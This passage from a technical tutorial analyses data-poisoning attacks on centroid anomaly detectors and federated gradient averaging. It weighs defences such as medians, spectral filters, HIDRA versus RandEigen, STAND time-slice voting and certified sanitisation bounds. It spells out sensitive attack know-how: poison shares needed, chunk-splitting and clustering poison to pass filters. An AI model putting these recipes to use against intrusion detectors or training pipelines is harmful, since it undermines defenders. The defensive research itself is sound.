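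The median is less precise than the mean on clean data. Martin and Zamar (1991), in *Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location*, put its efficiency for normal data at 2/π, or 64 percent, so the median of 1,000 points is about as precise as the mean of 640. They warn that this may be unacceptably low in some applications. For a window of 1,000 requests, the lost precision hardly matters, because the typical random error is 0.040σ for the median and 0.032σ for the mean, both far below the 0.14σ shift that an attacker with a 10 percent share of the data can cause.

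In a window of 20 points, the random error is 0.28σ for the median and 0.22σ for the mean, and a compromise between the two makes more sense. Fraiman and colleagues calculated which Huber threshold gives the narrowest reliable 95 percent interval. It was 1.16σ for 20 points with 5 percent contamination, but only 0.14σ for 500 points with 25 percent, which makes the estimate almost the median. The median also requires the detector to store its window, which average-out does not.

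### When the spread is unknown

The worked example took σ as given, but in practice the defender has to estimate it. This affects the centre much less than the radius. The median doesn't require an estimate of spread, but the Huber estimator's threshold is a multiple of σ, so poison that inflates the estimate also widens the threshold. In simulations in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), using an estimated spread raised the bias of a Huber estimator from 0.41 to 0.49 in one contaminated design and from 0.47 to 0.62 in another.

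A defender can prevent most of this by starting with a smaller threshold. Fraiman and colleagues did so for samples of 20 points with 10 percent contamination, and the guaranteed 95 percent interval grew only from ±0.622σ to ±0.624σ.

The radius is more vulnerable than the centre. Suppose the detector recalculates it after each round as three times the MAD. If 10 percent of the batch is poison at +3σ, the MAD must cover 55.6 percent of the honest points to include half the batch, so it rises to 1.14σ. The radius then grows from 3σ to 3.43σ and, with the median's shift of 0.14σ, the upper limit moves to 3.57σ. The detector therefore accepts the WebDAV request at 3.54σ. Recalculating the radius lowers the share of poison the attacker needs from 29 percent to just under 10 percent.

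The result is worse with the mean and the standard deviation, because one round of poisoning at a 10 percent share raises the standard deviation to 1.31σ and the upper limit to 4.22σ. The attacker can then widen the radius indefinitely by placing each new batch at the latest limit. Kloft and Laskov avoided this by keeping the radius fixed.

An attacker can also make the estimated spread too small. Rousseeuw calls this implosion, and calls the opposite failure explosion. If the 10 percent of poison sits exactly at the centre, where it looks normal, the MAD falls to 0.87σ and a radius of three MADs shrinks to 2.62σ. The detector then flags about 0.9 percent of honest points instead of 0.27 percent.

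### When honest data are skewed

Request lengths are often skewed, with many short requests and a few very long ones. The mean then lies above the median even without an attack, and a radius that extends equally far in both directions fits the data badly. If lengths follow an exponential distribution, which falls away steadily from zero, the median lies 0.31σ below the mean and the MAD is only 0.71σ. A rule that accepts requests within three MADs of the median would flag 5.9 percent of honest requests, more than 20 times as many as with normal data.

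One remedy is to set a different limit on each side. Rousseeuw describes a rule that starts from the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data) and extends the limit on the longer side according to a robust measure of skewness. This rule fits skewed data better, but the quartiles and the skewness measure each have a breakdown point of only 25 percent, half that of the median.

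Skewness also weakens the guarantee for the centre. If a tenth of a site's requests are long uploads and the rest are short, the long ones could all come from honest users or all from an attacker. The data are the same either way, but the long uploads should count towards the mean only if they are honest. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, if the defender knows only that the honest data have a standard deviation of at most σ, the unavoidable error in the mean is proportional to √ν instead of ν, so halving the attacker's share ν reduces the error by only 29 percent.

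The best estimator also depends on what the defender knows about the honest data. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) reports that the trimmed mean achieves the best possible order of error when the defender knows only that the data's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The median can fail in this case because it may remain far from the mean even on clean data.

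The median is also vulnerable when few honest points lie near the middle. Suppose 52 percent of a site's requests are about 200 bytes long and 48 percent are about 800, so the median is about 200 bytes. If an attacker adds requests of about 800 bytes, and the detector accepts them, the short requests lose their majority once the attacker's make up 4 percent of the traffic. The median then jumps to about 800 bytes, while the same requests raise the mean by only about 12 bytes. A defender should therefore plot the honest values of a feature before replacing the mean.

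## Estimating a robust centre when there are many features

The simplest way to extend the median to many features is to take the median of each one separately. The error in each feature is then no larger than in the one-feature case, but the errors add up. If the estimate is off by b in each of d features, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between the estimated centre and the true one:

total error = √(b² + b² + … + b²) = b√d

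If the estimate is off by b in each of d features, the total error is b√d, which is 16b for 256 features. When the honest data are normally distributed, b is proportional to the attacker's share ν, so the total error grows like ν√d. If the defender knows only that the honest data have bounded variance, b can be proportional to √ν, and the total error grows like √(νd). Choudhary and colleagues list this as the worst-case bound for feature-by-feature medians and trimmed means.

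### The running example with 256 features

Suppose each honest request has 256 independent features, all normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The detector has a fixed radius, collects a large batch of accepted requests and takes the median of each feature. The attacker can add requests but not remove any. The attack request has the usual margin of 0.18 radii and differs from the average request by the same amount in every feature.

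The squared distance of an honest request from the centre is the sum of 256 squared deviations, each σ² on average, so a typical request lies about 16σ away, and most distances are close to this value. The squared distances follow a scaled chi-squared distribution, with 99.9 percent of them below 331.7σ². A radius of 18.2σ, the square root of that figure, therefore gives a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

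The attacker has to move the centre by 0.18 × 18.2σ = 3.28σ in total, but by only 3.28σ/16 = 0.205σ in each feature. The median's equation from the previous section then gives

ν = 1 − 1 / (2Φ(0.205)) = 1 − 1 / (2 × 0.581) = 0.14

About 14 percent poison is enough to defeat the median, slightly less than the 15 percent that defeats the filtered mean (the mean of all requests that pass the distance test). With one feature, the median roughly doubled the share the attacker needed. The same calculation for other numbers of features, always with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, shows how this advantage disappears:

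| Features | Radius | Shift needed in each feature | Share that defeats the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29σ | 0.59σ | 31% |
| 16 | 6.27σ | 0.28σ | 18% |
| 64 | 10.2σ | 0.23σ | 15.4% |
| 256 | 18.2σ | 0.205σ | 14.0% |
| 1,024 | 34.2σ | 0.19σ | 13.2% |

A poison share of 15.3 percent defeats the filtered mean in every row, because each poison point pulls the mean by a fixed fraction of the radius, regardless of the number of features.

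The poisoned requests in this attack look ordinary. A request that is 1σ above average in every feature lies 16σ from the centre, about as far as a typical honest request. In any single feature, about one honest request in six has a higher value.

Trimming doesn't help either. Suppose the attacker places the poison on the boundary, 1.14σ above average in every feature, and the defender trims the top and bottom 10 percent of each feature's values. This removes only clean values, those more than about 1.19σ from average, so the poison makes up a larger share of what remains, and the attack succeeds with 14.4 percent of the data poisoned.

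The attacker needs less of the training data to defeat the median when the attack request differs from the average in more features. If it differed in only one of the 256 features, the attacker would need almost half the data. The share falls to 37 percent if the difference is spread over 16 features and to 24 percent if it is spread over 64. Feature-by-feature medians therefore protect well against attacks that stand out in a few features, but web exploits may stand out in many, since a request of average length contains up to 487 different three-byte runs. A more basic problem with the real web data is that most three-byte runs are absent from most requests, so their medians would be zero and the centre would lose most of its information about normal traffic.

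### Medians that use all features together

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. Each data point pulls on it with the same force, however far away it is. Honest points surround the centre, so most of their pulls cancel out, while the attacker's all act in one direction. When the estimate has moved by m, the average honest point pulls it back with a force of about m/√(256σ² + m²). To hold it at 3.28σ, the attacker needs

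ν = (1 − ν) × 3.28 / √(256 + 3.28²), which gives ν = 0.167

This is only slightly better than the filtered mean. Diakonikolas and Kane confirm that the geometric median's error can also grow like ν√d.

The Tukey median is harder to move. It is the point with the greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that a plane through it can leave on one side. To shift the Tukey median, an attacker has to outweigh the honest points in every direction at once.

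For normal data with equal spread in all directions, the Tukey median's worst-case error does not depend on the number of features, d. Zuo, Cui and Young (2004), in *Influence Function and Maximum Bias of Projection Depth Based Estimators*, put its breakdown point at one third, so the attacker in the running example would need to poison nearly a third of the training data to move the median arbitrarily far. However, they found that its error grows like √d for some other distributions. Computing the median exactly is infeasible for 256 features because the running time of the known methods grows exponentially with d.

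A related estimator, the projection median, measures how many MADs a candidate centre lies from the data's median along each direction and chooses the candidate whose largest distance is smallest. Adrover and Yohai (2002), in *Projection estimates of multivariate location*, showed that for data with equal spread in all directions, the projection median's maximum bias is about twice that of the one-feature median, whatever the number of features. Its breakdown point is one half, but computing it also requires a search over all directions.

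The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimates the centre as the mean of the most tightly packed part of the data. It considers subsets of a fixed size, often about half the points, and picks the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The covariance matrix records how the features vary, separately and together, and its determinant measures the volume the points occupy. Good approximate algorithms exist for finding this subset. It must contain more points than there are features, because otherwise the determinant is always zero. With 256 features and subsets of half the data, the window must hold more than 512 requests. Adrover and Yohai found that the MCD's maximum bias also increases with the number of features, even for normally distributed data.

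### Spectral filtering step by step

Until 2016, defenders had to choose between fast methods whose error grew with the number of features and accurate methods that were too slow to use. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, published that year, introduced a filter that avoids this choice. The filter relies on the fact that poison can move the mean far only if many poison points shift it in roughly the same direction, which stretches the data along that direction. It can miss poison points that lie in random directions, because their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

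The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the current points, and find the direction v along which their variance is greatest. This is the covariance matrix's leading eigenvector, and the variance along it is the largest eigenvalue.
2. If that variance is no larger than clean data would allow, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, give each point x a score equal to its squared distance from the mean along v, or (v · (x − mean))².
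4. Remove each point with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, or reduce its weight by that fraction. Then go back to step 1.

In the running example, suppose 14 percent of the batch is poison on the boundary, 18.2σ from the honest centre. The mean moves by 2.55σ. The variance along the attack direction rises from σ² to about 41σ², so the filter picks that direction. Every poison point scores 245σ², while honest points average 7.5σ². The first round removes all the poison and about 3 percent of the honest requests, leaving an error of roughly 0.02σ.

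A more careful attacker can divide the poison among several directions, so the filter has to find a new direction after each round. It always removes the point with the highest score, so it eventually stops. It can't avoid removing some honest points, but Diakonikolas and Kane show how to choose scores so that the filter is expected to remove at least as many poison points as honest ones. Their version scores only the most distant fraction ν of the points and leaves the rest alone.

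Points can be removed by gradually reducing their weights, which avoids randomness but may take as many rounds as there are poison points. Drawing one random threshold and removing every point that scores above it usually took only a few rounds on real data.

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) tested the filter with hundreds of features. The error of all the earlier methods grew with the number of features, while the filter's error stayed nearly constant and was almost indistinguishable from ordinary sampling error.

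### Why the error is of order √ν

The stopping rule limits the bias. Suppose the filter stops with a share ν of poison still in the data, all at a distance Δ from the honest mean along some direction. The poison moves the overall mean by νΔ. The variance along that direction is

(1 − ν)σ² + ν(1 − ν)Δ²

If the filter stops at a variance of kσ² or less, this sum can be no larger than kσ². Solving for the shift gives

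νΔ ≤ σ √(ν(k − 1 + ν) / (1 − ν))

For small ν this is about σ√((k − 1)ν), which does not depend on the number of features. Spreading out the poisoned points would only add variance and reduce how far the attacker could shift the mean. If the filter also removed a fraction of order ν of the clean points, that would move the mean by at most a further amount of order √ν.

If the defender knows only a limit on the variance, no method can reduce the error below order √ν. If the data are normally distributed with a known covariance matrix, the filter can use a tighter threshold, and its error falls to order ν√(log(1/ν)). Diakonikolas and Kane describe a more elaborate filter that reaches order ν, the lowest possible, against attackers who can only add points.

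Choudhary and colleagues report that earlier work used thresholds between √20 (about 4.5) and 9 times the clean variance. In the running example with a 14 percent share, an attacker who keeps the variance just below the threshold can move the centre by 0.77σ or 1.15σ respectively, far short of the 3.28σ needed. The following table compares the shares an attacker needs for the closest and the farthest exploit, if both differ from the average equally in all 256 features:

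| Method | Margin 0.058 | Margin 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each feature | 5.0% | 14.0% |
| Filtered mean | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Geometric median | 6.2% | 16.7% |
| Spectral filter, threshold 9σ² | 12% | over half |
| Spectral filter, threshold √20σ² | 23% | over half |

The figures for the spectral filter apply to an attacker who avoids triggering any removal. An attacker who causes the filter to discard useful honest points might need a smaller share of the traffic. Even so, the filter protects far better than the other methods against the farthest exploit. An attacker who sends between an eighth and a quarter of the traffic can still reach the closest one.

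### What the filter has to know

The filter needs the variance of clean data to set its threshold. A detector that starts from a clean profile can measure this variance initially, but the measurement goes out of date as traffic changes. Features with different spreads also need rescaling before filtering, because otherwise the direction of greatest variance may just be that of the most variable feature.

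Most versions also need an upper limit on ν. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) presents one that does not.

The threshold must also allow for chance. With 1,000 clean requests and 256 features, the variance in the most stretched direction is about

(1 + √(256/1,000))² σ² = 2.27σ²

even though the true variance is σ² in every direction. A standard threshold for normal data, 1 + 3ν log(1/ν), is only 1.69σ² for ν = 0.1. A filter that used it would keep discarding honest requests.

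*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) added a term of √(d/n) to the threshold, where d is the number of features and n the number of points. With this and similar corrections, several filters came close to the accuracy of averaging only the clean points, even when there were more features than points. The best was quantum entropy scoring, which scores each point on all the directions of high variance together instead of only the highest. These results held only when the clean data were reasonably close to a normal distribution.

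### HIDRA and the cost of splitting vectors

The filter's guarantee holds only if it examines all features together. Choudhary and colleagues exploited this in HIDRA, a 2024 attack on the training of neural networks, not anomaly detectors. During training, many computers may each calculate a gradient, a vector specifying how to change each of the model's parameters. A server averages these vectors, and an attacker who controls some of the computers can send false ones.

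A gradient has one entry for each model parameter, and the networks in the HIDRA experiments had between 320,000 and 1.7 million parameters. Finding the direction of greatest variance takes about 150 seconds on one processor core even for vectors with only 10,000 entries. Practical versions of the filter therefore split each vector into chunks of 1,000 entries, filter each chunk separately and join the results.

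HIDRA places identical poison in each chunk, just close enough to the honest mean to keep the variance below the threshold, so the filter removes none of it. Each of the c chunks then has an error of order √ν, and these combine, by Pythagoras' theorem, to a total error of order √(νc). Since c is proportional to d, the error returns to order √(νd), the same as for feature-by-feature medians.

The experiments used 100 computers, and the attacker controlled 20 of them. In several cases, model accuracy fell from over 80 percent to below 10 percent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 94 to 7 percent. Earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5 percentage points in the same setting. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, an attacker who controlled 5 percent of the computers reduced accuracy by 74 percentage points. An attacker who saw only the gradients from the computers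 they controlled did almost as much damage on MNIST, but much less on CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs.

Chunking would weaken an anomaly detector in the same way. Suppose the defender in the running example splits the 256 features into 16 groups of 16 and filters each group with a threshold of √20σ². The attacker then has to move each group by only 0.82σ, and can do so over repeated rounds of poisoning with about a 16 percent share of the training data. A single filter over all 256 features would have stopped any minority attacker who used this strategy.

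A detector with a few hundred features does not need chunks. Finding the direction of greatest variance takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features, so if it takes 150 seconds for 10,000 features, it should take about 2.5 milliseconds for 256. For a window of 1,000 requests and a 14 percent share, the filter needs at most about 280 rounds. This step would then take less than a second in total, while the web server in the running example receives a request only every six seconds.

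Even the 16.8 million three-byte features are manageable if the window is small. The defender can compute the same direction from a 1,000-by-1,000 table of inner products between the stored requests, which is quick to fill because each request has few non-zero features.

### Faster filters since HIDRA

Before HIDRA, *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) gave the first faster filters whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the data, with an error that does not depend on d. But the running time also rises steeply as ν falls. Choudhary and colleagues put it at nd/ν⁶, and 1/ν⁶ is a million when ν is 10 percent.

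Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on the HIDRA attack, gave the most direct reply to it in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*. Their filter, RandEigen, first projects all vectors onto a much smaller number of random directions, which roughly preserves the distances between the vectors. It can then find the direction of greatest variance quickly without splitting the vectors into chunks. It also needs no variance threshold, because it stops when the greatest variance barely changes from one round to the next.

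With 20 percent of the computers running HIDRA, a model trained on MNIST with RandEigen reached 93.4 percent accuracy, compared with 9.8 percent for the chunked filter. On a sentence sentiment classification task, the figures were 92.7 and 43.7 percent. RandEigen took about 2 seconds per training step on MNIST instead of 37. It still worked with up to about one third of the computers running the attack, and without an attack it lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

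RandEigen's proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. The proof covers shares ν up to one twelfth and limits the error to √20(2/ν + 2)σ. This limit does not depend on d, but it is 116σ at a share of one twelfth and grows as the share shrinks. The radius in the running example is 18.2σ, so the limit is more than six radii, which is too loose to be useful against a targeted shift. Lee and colleagues also caution that an attack might achieve its aim without biasing any single average by much. An exploit with a margin of 0.058 radii needs only a small bias, so there is little reason to switch to RandEigen when a detector has few enough features for the full filter.

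*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) applies a spectral filter in a setting closer to anomaly detection, looking for changes in a stream of contaminated data. One technique subtracts neighbouring observations from each other so that the differences have a mean of zero, and their spread can be checked without knowing the centre. In a detector, this would roughly double the share of contaminated points, since one bad observation contaminates every difference it is used in.

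*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) speeds up filters that detect only errors concentrated in a few features. Such a filter would suit exploits that differ from normal traffic in a few features, but it could miss the evenly spread attack in the running example. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) treats the choice of weights as an optimisation problem and proposes a method that needs fewer steps, although each step takes more computation when there are many features.

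Clean data can also help. In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined a large contaminated dataset with a small clean one to average gradients. This removed the √d from the error and worked significantly better than using either dataset alone. A web server's operator could build a similar clean set by checking a sample of requests by hand, but would have to renew it whenever normal traffic changed.

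Like the long uploads in the previous section, an honest minority can look like an attack to a spectral filter. If one tenth of a site's visitors use a new application whose requests all differ from the rest in the same way, the filter removes those requests, and the detector may keep flagging them until they make up a much larger share of the traffic. Raising the filter's threshold would let them in, along with any poison that stretches the data no further than they do.

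## Filtering the training data before each update

Sanitisation removes suspicious points from the training data before training. Unlike a robust estimator, it doesn't change how the detector computes its centre, so a defender can add it to almost any detector. Deciding which points are suspicious is hard. A filter can measure each point's distance from a centre, reuse the current detector, or compare each point with many small models, each trained on data from a different period.

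### Distance filters and detectors that filter for themselves

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, define two distance filters. The sphere filter keeps a point x if it lies close enough to a centre μ overall. The slab filter keeps it if it lies close enough along one chosen direction a:

sphere: ‖x − μ‖ ≤ s

slab: |(x − μ) · a| ≤ t

Both were designed for two-class classifiers, where a is the direction of the line between the class centres. An anomaly detector has only one class, but a defender worried about a particular exploit could use the direction from the centre to that exploit as a.

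A slab would help in the running example with 256 features. The sphere alone lets the attacker place poison 18.2σ from the centre in the attack direction. Honest requests rarely lie more than 3σ away in any one direction, so a slab with t = 3σ would discard only 0.27 percent of them. The attacker needs to move the centre by 3.28σ, which is impossible if every training point lies within 3σ of the original centre along that direction. The closest exploit requires a shift of only 1.06σ, but the slab would raise the share of the data the attacker needs from 5.5 percent to 35 percent. However, a slab protects only against exploits that lie roughly in its direction, and it must stay where it was when the data were clean.

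The filter that takes the least computation is the detector itself, if it learns only from points it has just accepted, as Kloft and Laskov's detector does. Another version trains a model on all the data, discards the points that the model fits worst, and trains again. Neither version removes points just inside the boundary, which are the most effective poison against a centroid detector.

### Voting by slices of time

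Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2007), in *STAND*, developed a filter that uses the time at which each packet arrived. They reasoned that any particular attack usually appears in only a few short periods of a long recording, while normal traffic appears throughout. The method works with any detector that can label a packet as normal or abnormal:

1. Divide the training data into N slices of a few hours each.
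2. Train a separate copy of the detector, called a micro-model, on each slice.
3. Test every packet against all N micro-models. Micro-model i gives packet j the label L = 0 if the packet looks normal and L = 1 if it looks abnormal.
4. Compute the packet's score, which is the weighted share of micro-models that label it abnormal:

score(j) = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_N L_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

5. Train the final detector on the packets whose score is no higher than a threshold V.

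The weights can all be equal, or each can be the number of packets in the slice. Weighting by packet count worked slightly better. The defender can also train an "abnormal model" on the discarded packets.

Suppose a share p of the micro-models has learned an attack as normal, and all the others flag it. With equal weights, the attack's score is 1 − p, so the filter removes it only if

1 − p > V, or p < 1 − V

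With a simple majority vote (V = 0.5), the method works as long as the attack has poisoned fewer than half the slices. A lower threshold tolerates more poisoned slices but removes more legitimate traffic. At V = 0.35, the filter can remove an attack that has poisoned up to 65 percent of the slices, but it also discards any legitimate packet that more than 35 percent of the micro-models flag as abnormal. If a site runs a legitimate job only on Mondays, about six-sevenths of the micro-models will be trained on slices that don't include it. The filter will probably discard that traffic, and the finished detector may raise an alarm every Monday.

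Short slices may contain too little traffic to train a good micro-model, while long ones leave fewer models to vote. Three-hour slices worked best in the tests.

### The test on 500 hours of traffic

Cretu and colleagues recorded 500 hours of traffic, about four million packets with content, from three servers named www, www1 and lists. They trained micro-models on the first 300 hours, filtered the next 100 hours and trained the final detector on the result, then tested it on the last 100. The traffic contained real attacks on phpBB, a program for running web forums.

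The tests used two detectors, Anagram and Payl. Anagram stores the short byte sequences that occur in the training data and flags packets with too many unfamiliar ones. Payl compares each byte value's frequency in a packet with its usual frequency in packets of that length.

| Server and detector | Attacks caught, unfiltered | Attacks caught, filtered | False positives, unfiltered | False positives, filtered |
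|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1, Anagram | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| www1, Payl | 0% | 77% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| www, Anagram | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| www, Payl | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| lists, Anagram | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| lists, Payl | 64% | 87% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Without filtering, Anagram caught no attacks because it had learned them as normal traffic. Making it more sensitive would have added false alarms without catching more attacks. Giving it signatures of known attacks raised its detection rate to only 17 to 20 percent. Even after filtering, Payl missed some attacks because their byte frequencies resembled those of normal traffic, a problem that cleaner training data cannot fix.

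Filtering increased false alarms by widely varying amounts. The test traffic for www1 contained about 775,000 packets, of which 99 were attacks. On that traffic, filtering raised Anagram's false alarms over 100 hours from about 540 to 775, and Payl's from about 6,500 to 51,000.

Cretu and colleagues suggest sending flagged packets to a "shadow server", a closely monitored copy of the real server that detects whether a packet does harm. One such system runs 44 times slower than normal. If only flagged packets go through it, the average delay grows by a factor of 1 + 43 × the false positive rate. Anagram would add about 4 percent to the delay on www1, but Payl would make the service nearly four times slower.

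These results come from the settings that caught the most attacks, with V between 0.15 and 0.45. They also depend on having many micro-models. With all 100 micro-models, Anagram's false positive rate on www1 was just under 0.1 percent. With ten it was 0.3 percent, and with one it was 99 percent, because a single three-hour slice contains too little of the variety in a site's normal traffic.

### An attacker who is always present

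The phpBB attackers were trying to break into forums, not to defeat the filter. A patient attacker could send the same attack during every time slice. In *Casting out Demons*, the later published account of the method, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues acknowledge that it fails against such persistent attacks, and that its assumptions may also fail during a flood of malicious traffic or while a worm is spreading.

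In the *STAND* experiments, Cretu and colleagues inserted the same attack packet into every slice of the training data and into the data for the final detector. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 percent on all three servers to 29 percent on www1, 38 percent on www and 36 percent on lists.

This attack requires very little traffic. The vote counts slices rather than packets, so if the detector learns a byte sequence from a single occurrence, an attacker can poison every slice by sending one packet every three hours. The web server in the running example receives about 1,800 requests in that time, so the attacker's share would be under 0.06 percent. A centroid detector is harder to poison this way because one request among 1,800 barely moves a micro-model's centre.

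However, voting does little to stop a targeted shift against a centroid detector. Even micro-models trained on clean slices will accept the attacker's boundary points, so these points score close to zero and pass the filter.

Disguising each copy of an attack differently does not help an attacker who wants Anagram to learn the attack as normal. Cretu and colleagues generated 2,100 disguised versions of malicious code with CLET, a tool that gives each copy different bytes. They put 20 in each of 100 slices and the remaining 100 versions in the data for the final detector. Every micro-model flagged those 100 versions, because on average 82 percent of their byte sequences were unfamiliar.

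### Comparing several sites

For persistent attacks, Cretu and colleagues propose that several sites exchange their abnormal models. An attack that has become part of normal traffic at one site may still be rare at another, where the local vote will have removed it. The poisoned site can then use the other site's abnormal model to identify the traffic as suspicious. Normal models are less useful to exchange because ordinary traffic differs between sites.

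A site can use other sites' abnormal models in two ways. The faster method deletes every byte sequence from the local model that also appears in another site's abnormal model. The slower method removes the training packets that match an abnormal model, then retrains the local model. In each test, one of the three servers was poisoned. Before the sites exchanged models, the poisoned servers caught between 45 and 52 percent of attacks. Both methods restored detection to 100 percent.

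The fast method took 14 to 26 seconds, but the false positive rate rose from 0.10 to 0.24 percent on www1 and from 0.27 to 0.71 percent on www. Some of the deleted sequences were legitimate at the site that lost them. The slow method avoided this increase but took 11 to 33 minutes. Cretu and colleagues warn that a malicious partner could exploit the fast method by sending an abnormal model that contains another site's normal traffic. Partners would therefore need to prove who they are.

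The exchange helps only if another site has received the attack and filtered it out. If an attacker uses an exploit against only one site, the other sites have no examples from which to recognise it. The boundary points of a targeted shift are also specific to one site's profile, so they may never appear at other sites.

In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues later worked on automating the detector's daily calibration and updates, which otherwise often need a human expert. Automation makes frequent updates practical, but it removes a person who might notice a gradual change.

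### Poison that looks dense

Other filters remove isolated points. A nearest-neighbour filter removes a point if its k-th closest neighbour is far away. DBSCAN, a clustering method, keeps points that have enough neighbours within a set distance, along with those neighbours, and treats the rest as outliers.

According to *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, DBSCAN should work when the clean data are plentiful and dense, and the poison is sparse or forms small clusters well away from them. Accidental errors usually fit this pattern, but an attacker can avoid it by putting several poison points almost on top of each other, so that each has close neighbours.

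In the running example with 256 features, such poison would look more normal than honest traffic. Two honest requests are typically √(2 × 256)σ, or about 23σ, apart, and even the nearest of 1,000 other honest requests is usually about 20σ away. Half a dozen nearly identical poison requests would each have neighbours much closer than that. Removing exact duplicates would not help, because the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy.

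Having many features also makes density harder to measure. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* shows that the difficulty depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary. When this is high, the defender needs far more clean data before the normal region is dense enough for outliers to stand out.

Instead of relying on these rules of thumb, a defender could search for the best set of points to remove. The same work proves that this problem is NP-complete even for a simple one-class support vector machine, which separates the data from a single reference point by the widest possible gap. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems efficiently in every case.

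### Certified limits for fixed filters

A filter that stops known attacks may still fail against a better one, so Steinhardt and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do. Their work concerns classifiers and assumes the attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible, rather than to get one chosen point accepted.

Their calculation uses a loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits a data point and is never negative. They first assume that there is enough data for the loss on new examples to be close to the loss on the clean training data. Adding the loss on the poison can only increase the total. Training then picks the model with the lowest total loss, so any other model θ has a total at least as high. Finally, the filter limits how badly θ can fit a poison point. Together, these steps give, approximately,

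loss on new data ≤ (average loss of θ on clean data) + ν/(1 − ν) × (highest loss of θ at any point the filter accepts)

This holds for every θ, so the defender can search for the one that gives the lowest limit. The search alternates between finding the accepted point that the current model fits worst and adjusting the model to fit that point better. The points it finds also form a real attack. On two image datasets, this attack came very close to the calculated limit, so there was little room for a stronger one.

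The guarantee requires a filter that poisoned data cannot change. Steinhardt and colleagues combined the sphere and slab filters and gave them the true centres of the clean classes, which a real defender would not know. They also assumed that the combined filter removes no important clean points.

One image dataset contained handwritten 1s and 7s, and the other contained dogs and fish. The attacker added poison equal to 30 percent of the clean data, or ν = 23 percent of the total. None of the attempted attacks raised the error rate above 4 percent on either dataset. The certified limits were 7 percent for the digits and 10 percent for the animals.

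The same filters worked much less well on text. On 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, which the classifier had to sort into positive and negative, poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data raised the error rate from 12 to 23 percent. The centres of the two classes are close together in these data. There are also 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and many of the words are irrelevant to the task, which gives the attacker many ways to alter a review without moving it outside the filter.

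The certificate is much simpler for a centroid detector. If a fixed sphere admits only points within r of the original centre, and honest points still average to that centre, a share ν of poison can move the mean by at most νr, a displacement of ν in units of r. This limit holds for any choice of poison points and any number of retraining rounds. An attacker in the running example would need a share of at least 18 percent.

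### When the poison moves the filter

In practice, a defender has to estimate the filter's centres from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues did this, the digits and the animals remained safe as long as the poison amounted to no more than 5 percent of the clean data. At 30 percent, the attack raised the error rate from 1 to 40 percent on the digits and from 1 to 22 percent on the animals. With the fixed filter, the error rate had stayed at 4 percent or less.

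The attack worked mainly by rotating the slab. The attacker placed nearly all the poison at one location, which shifted the estimated centre of one class. This changed the direction of the line between the two centres, and the slab turned with it. The new slab accepted poison that the original would have rejected, and the sphere filter alone did not stop it.

### Attacks designed around the filter

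An attacker may not need to move the filter to get poisoned points past it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks on classifiers that had to get past five filters: the sphere, the slab, a nearest-neighbour filter, one that removes points the trained model fits badly, and one that removes points outside the main directions in which the data vary. Each filter removed 5 percent of each class.

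The attacker could add poison equal to only 3 percent of the clean data, too little to move the class centres far. This let the attacker treat the sphere and slab as almost fixed and search for the most damaging points inside them. To pass the other three filters, the attacker clustered the poison. Clustered points have close neighbours and can pull one of the data's main directions towards themselves, and a model that learns to fit one of them also fits the rest.

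An attacker can cluster poison points with almost no loss of effectiveness. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common types of classifier and a fixed convex filter, any result the attacker can achieve with many different poison points is also achievable by placing many copies at just two locations, one for each class.

The strongest attacks raised the error rate from 3 to 24 percent on the Enron spam dataset and from 12 to 29 percent on IMDB reviews. Each attack had to succeed against all five filters, tested one at a time. The filters stopped earlier attacks that didn't account for filtering.

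Without the sphere filter, an attacker could place poison arbitrarily far away and change the model almost at will. The slab filter reduced the error rate the attacker could reach by a few percentage points, and removing badly fitted points had a similar effect on the Enron data. The nearest-neighbour filter and the one based on the data's main directions contributed almost nothing. On the handwritten digits, where the certified limits were already low, the attack had little effect.

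The size of these effects does not carry over to anomaly detectors, because a few well-placed points can turn a classifier's boundary, while a centroid moves only in proportion to the attacker's share of the data. Choosing poison that satisfies the filter still works as a method, and the boundary points in Kloft and Laskov's attack are a simple example. Attacks could be stronger if they also placed poison so that the filter discards especially useful honest points, an option Koh and colleagues left out.

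### A filter that follows the last profile

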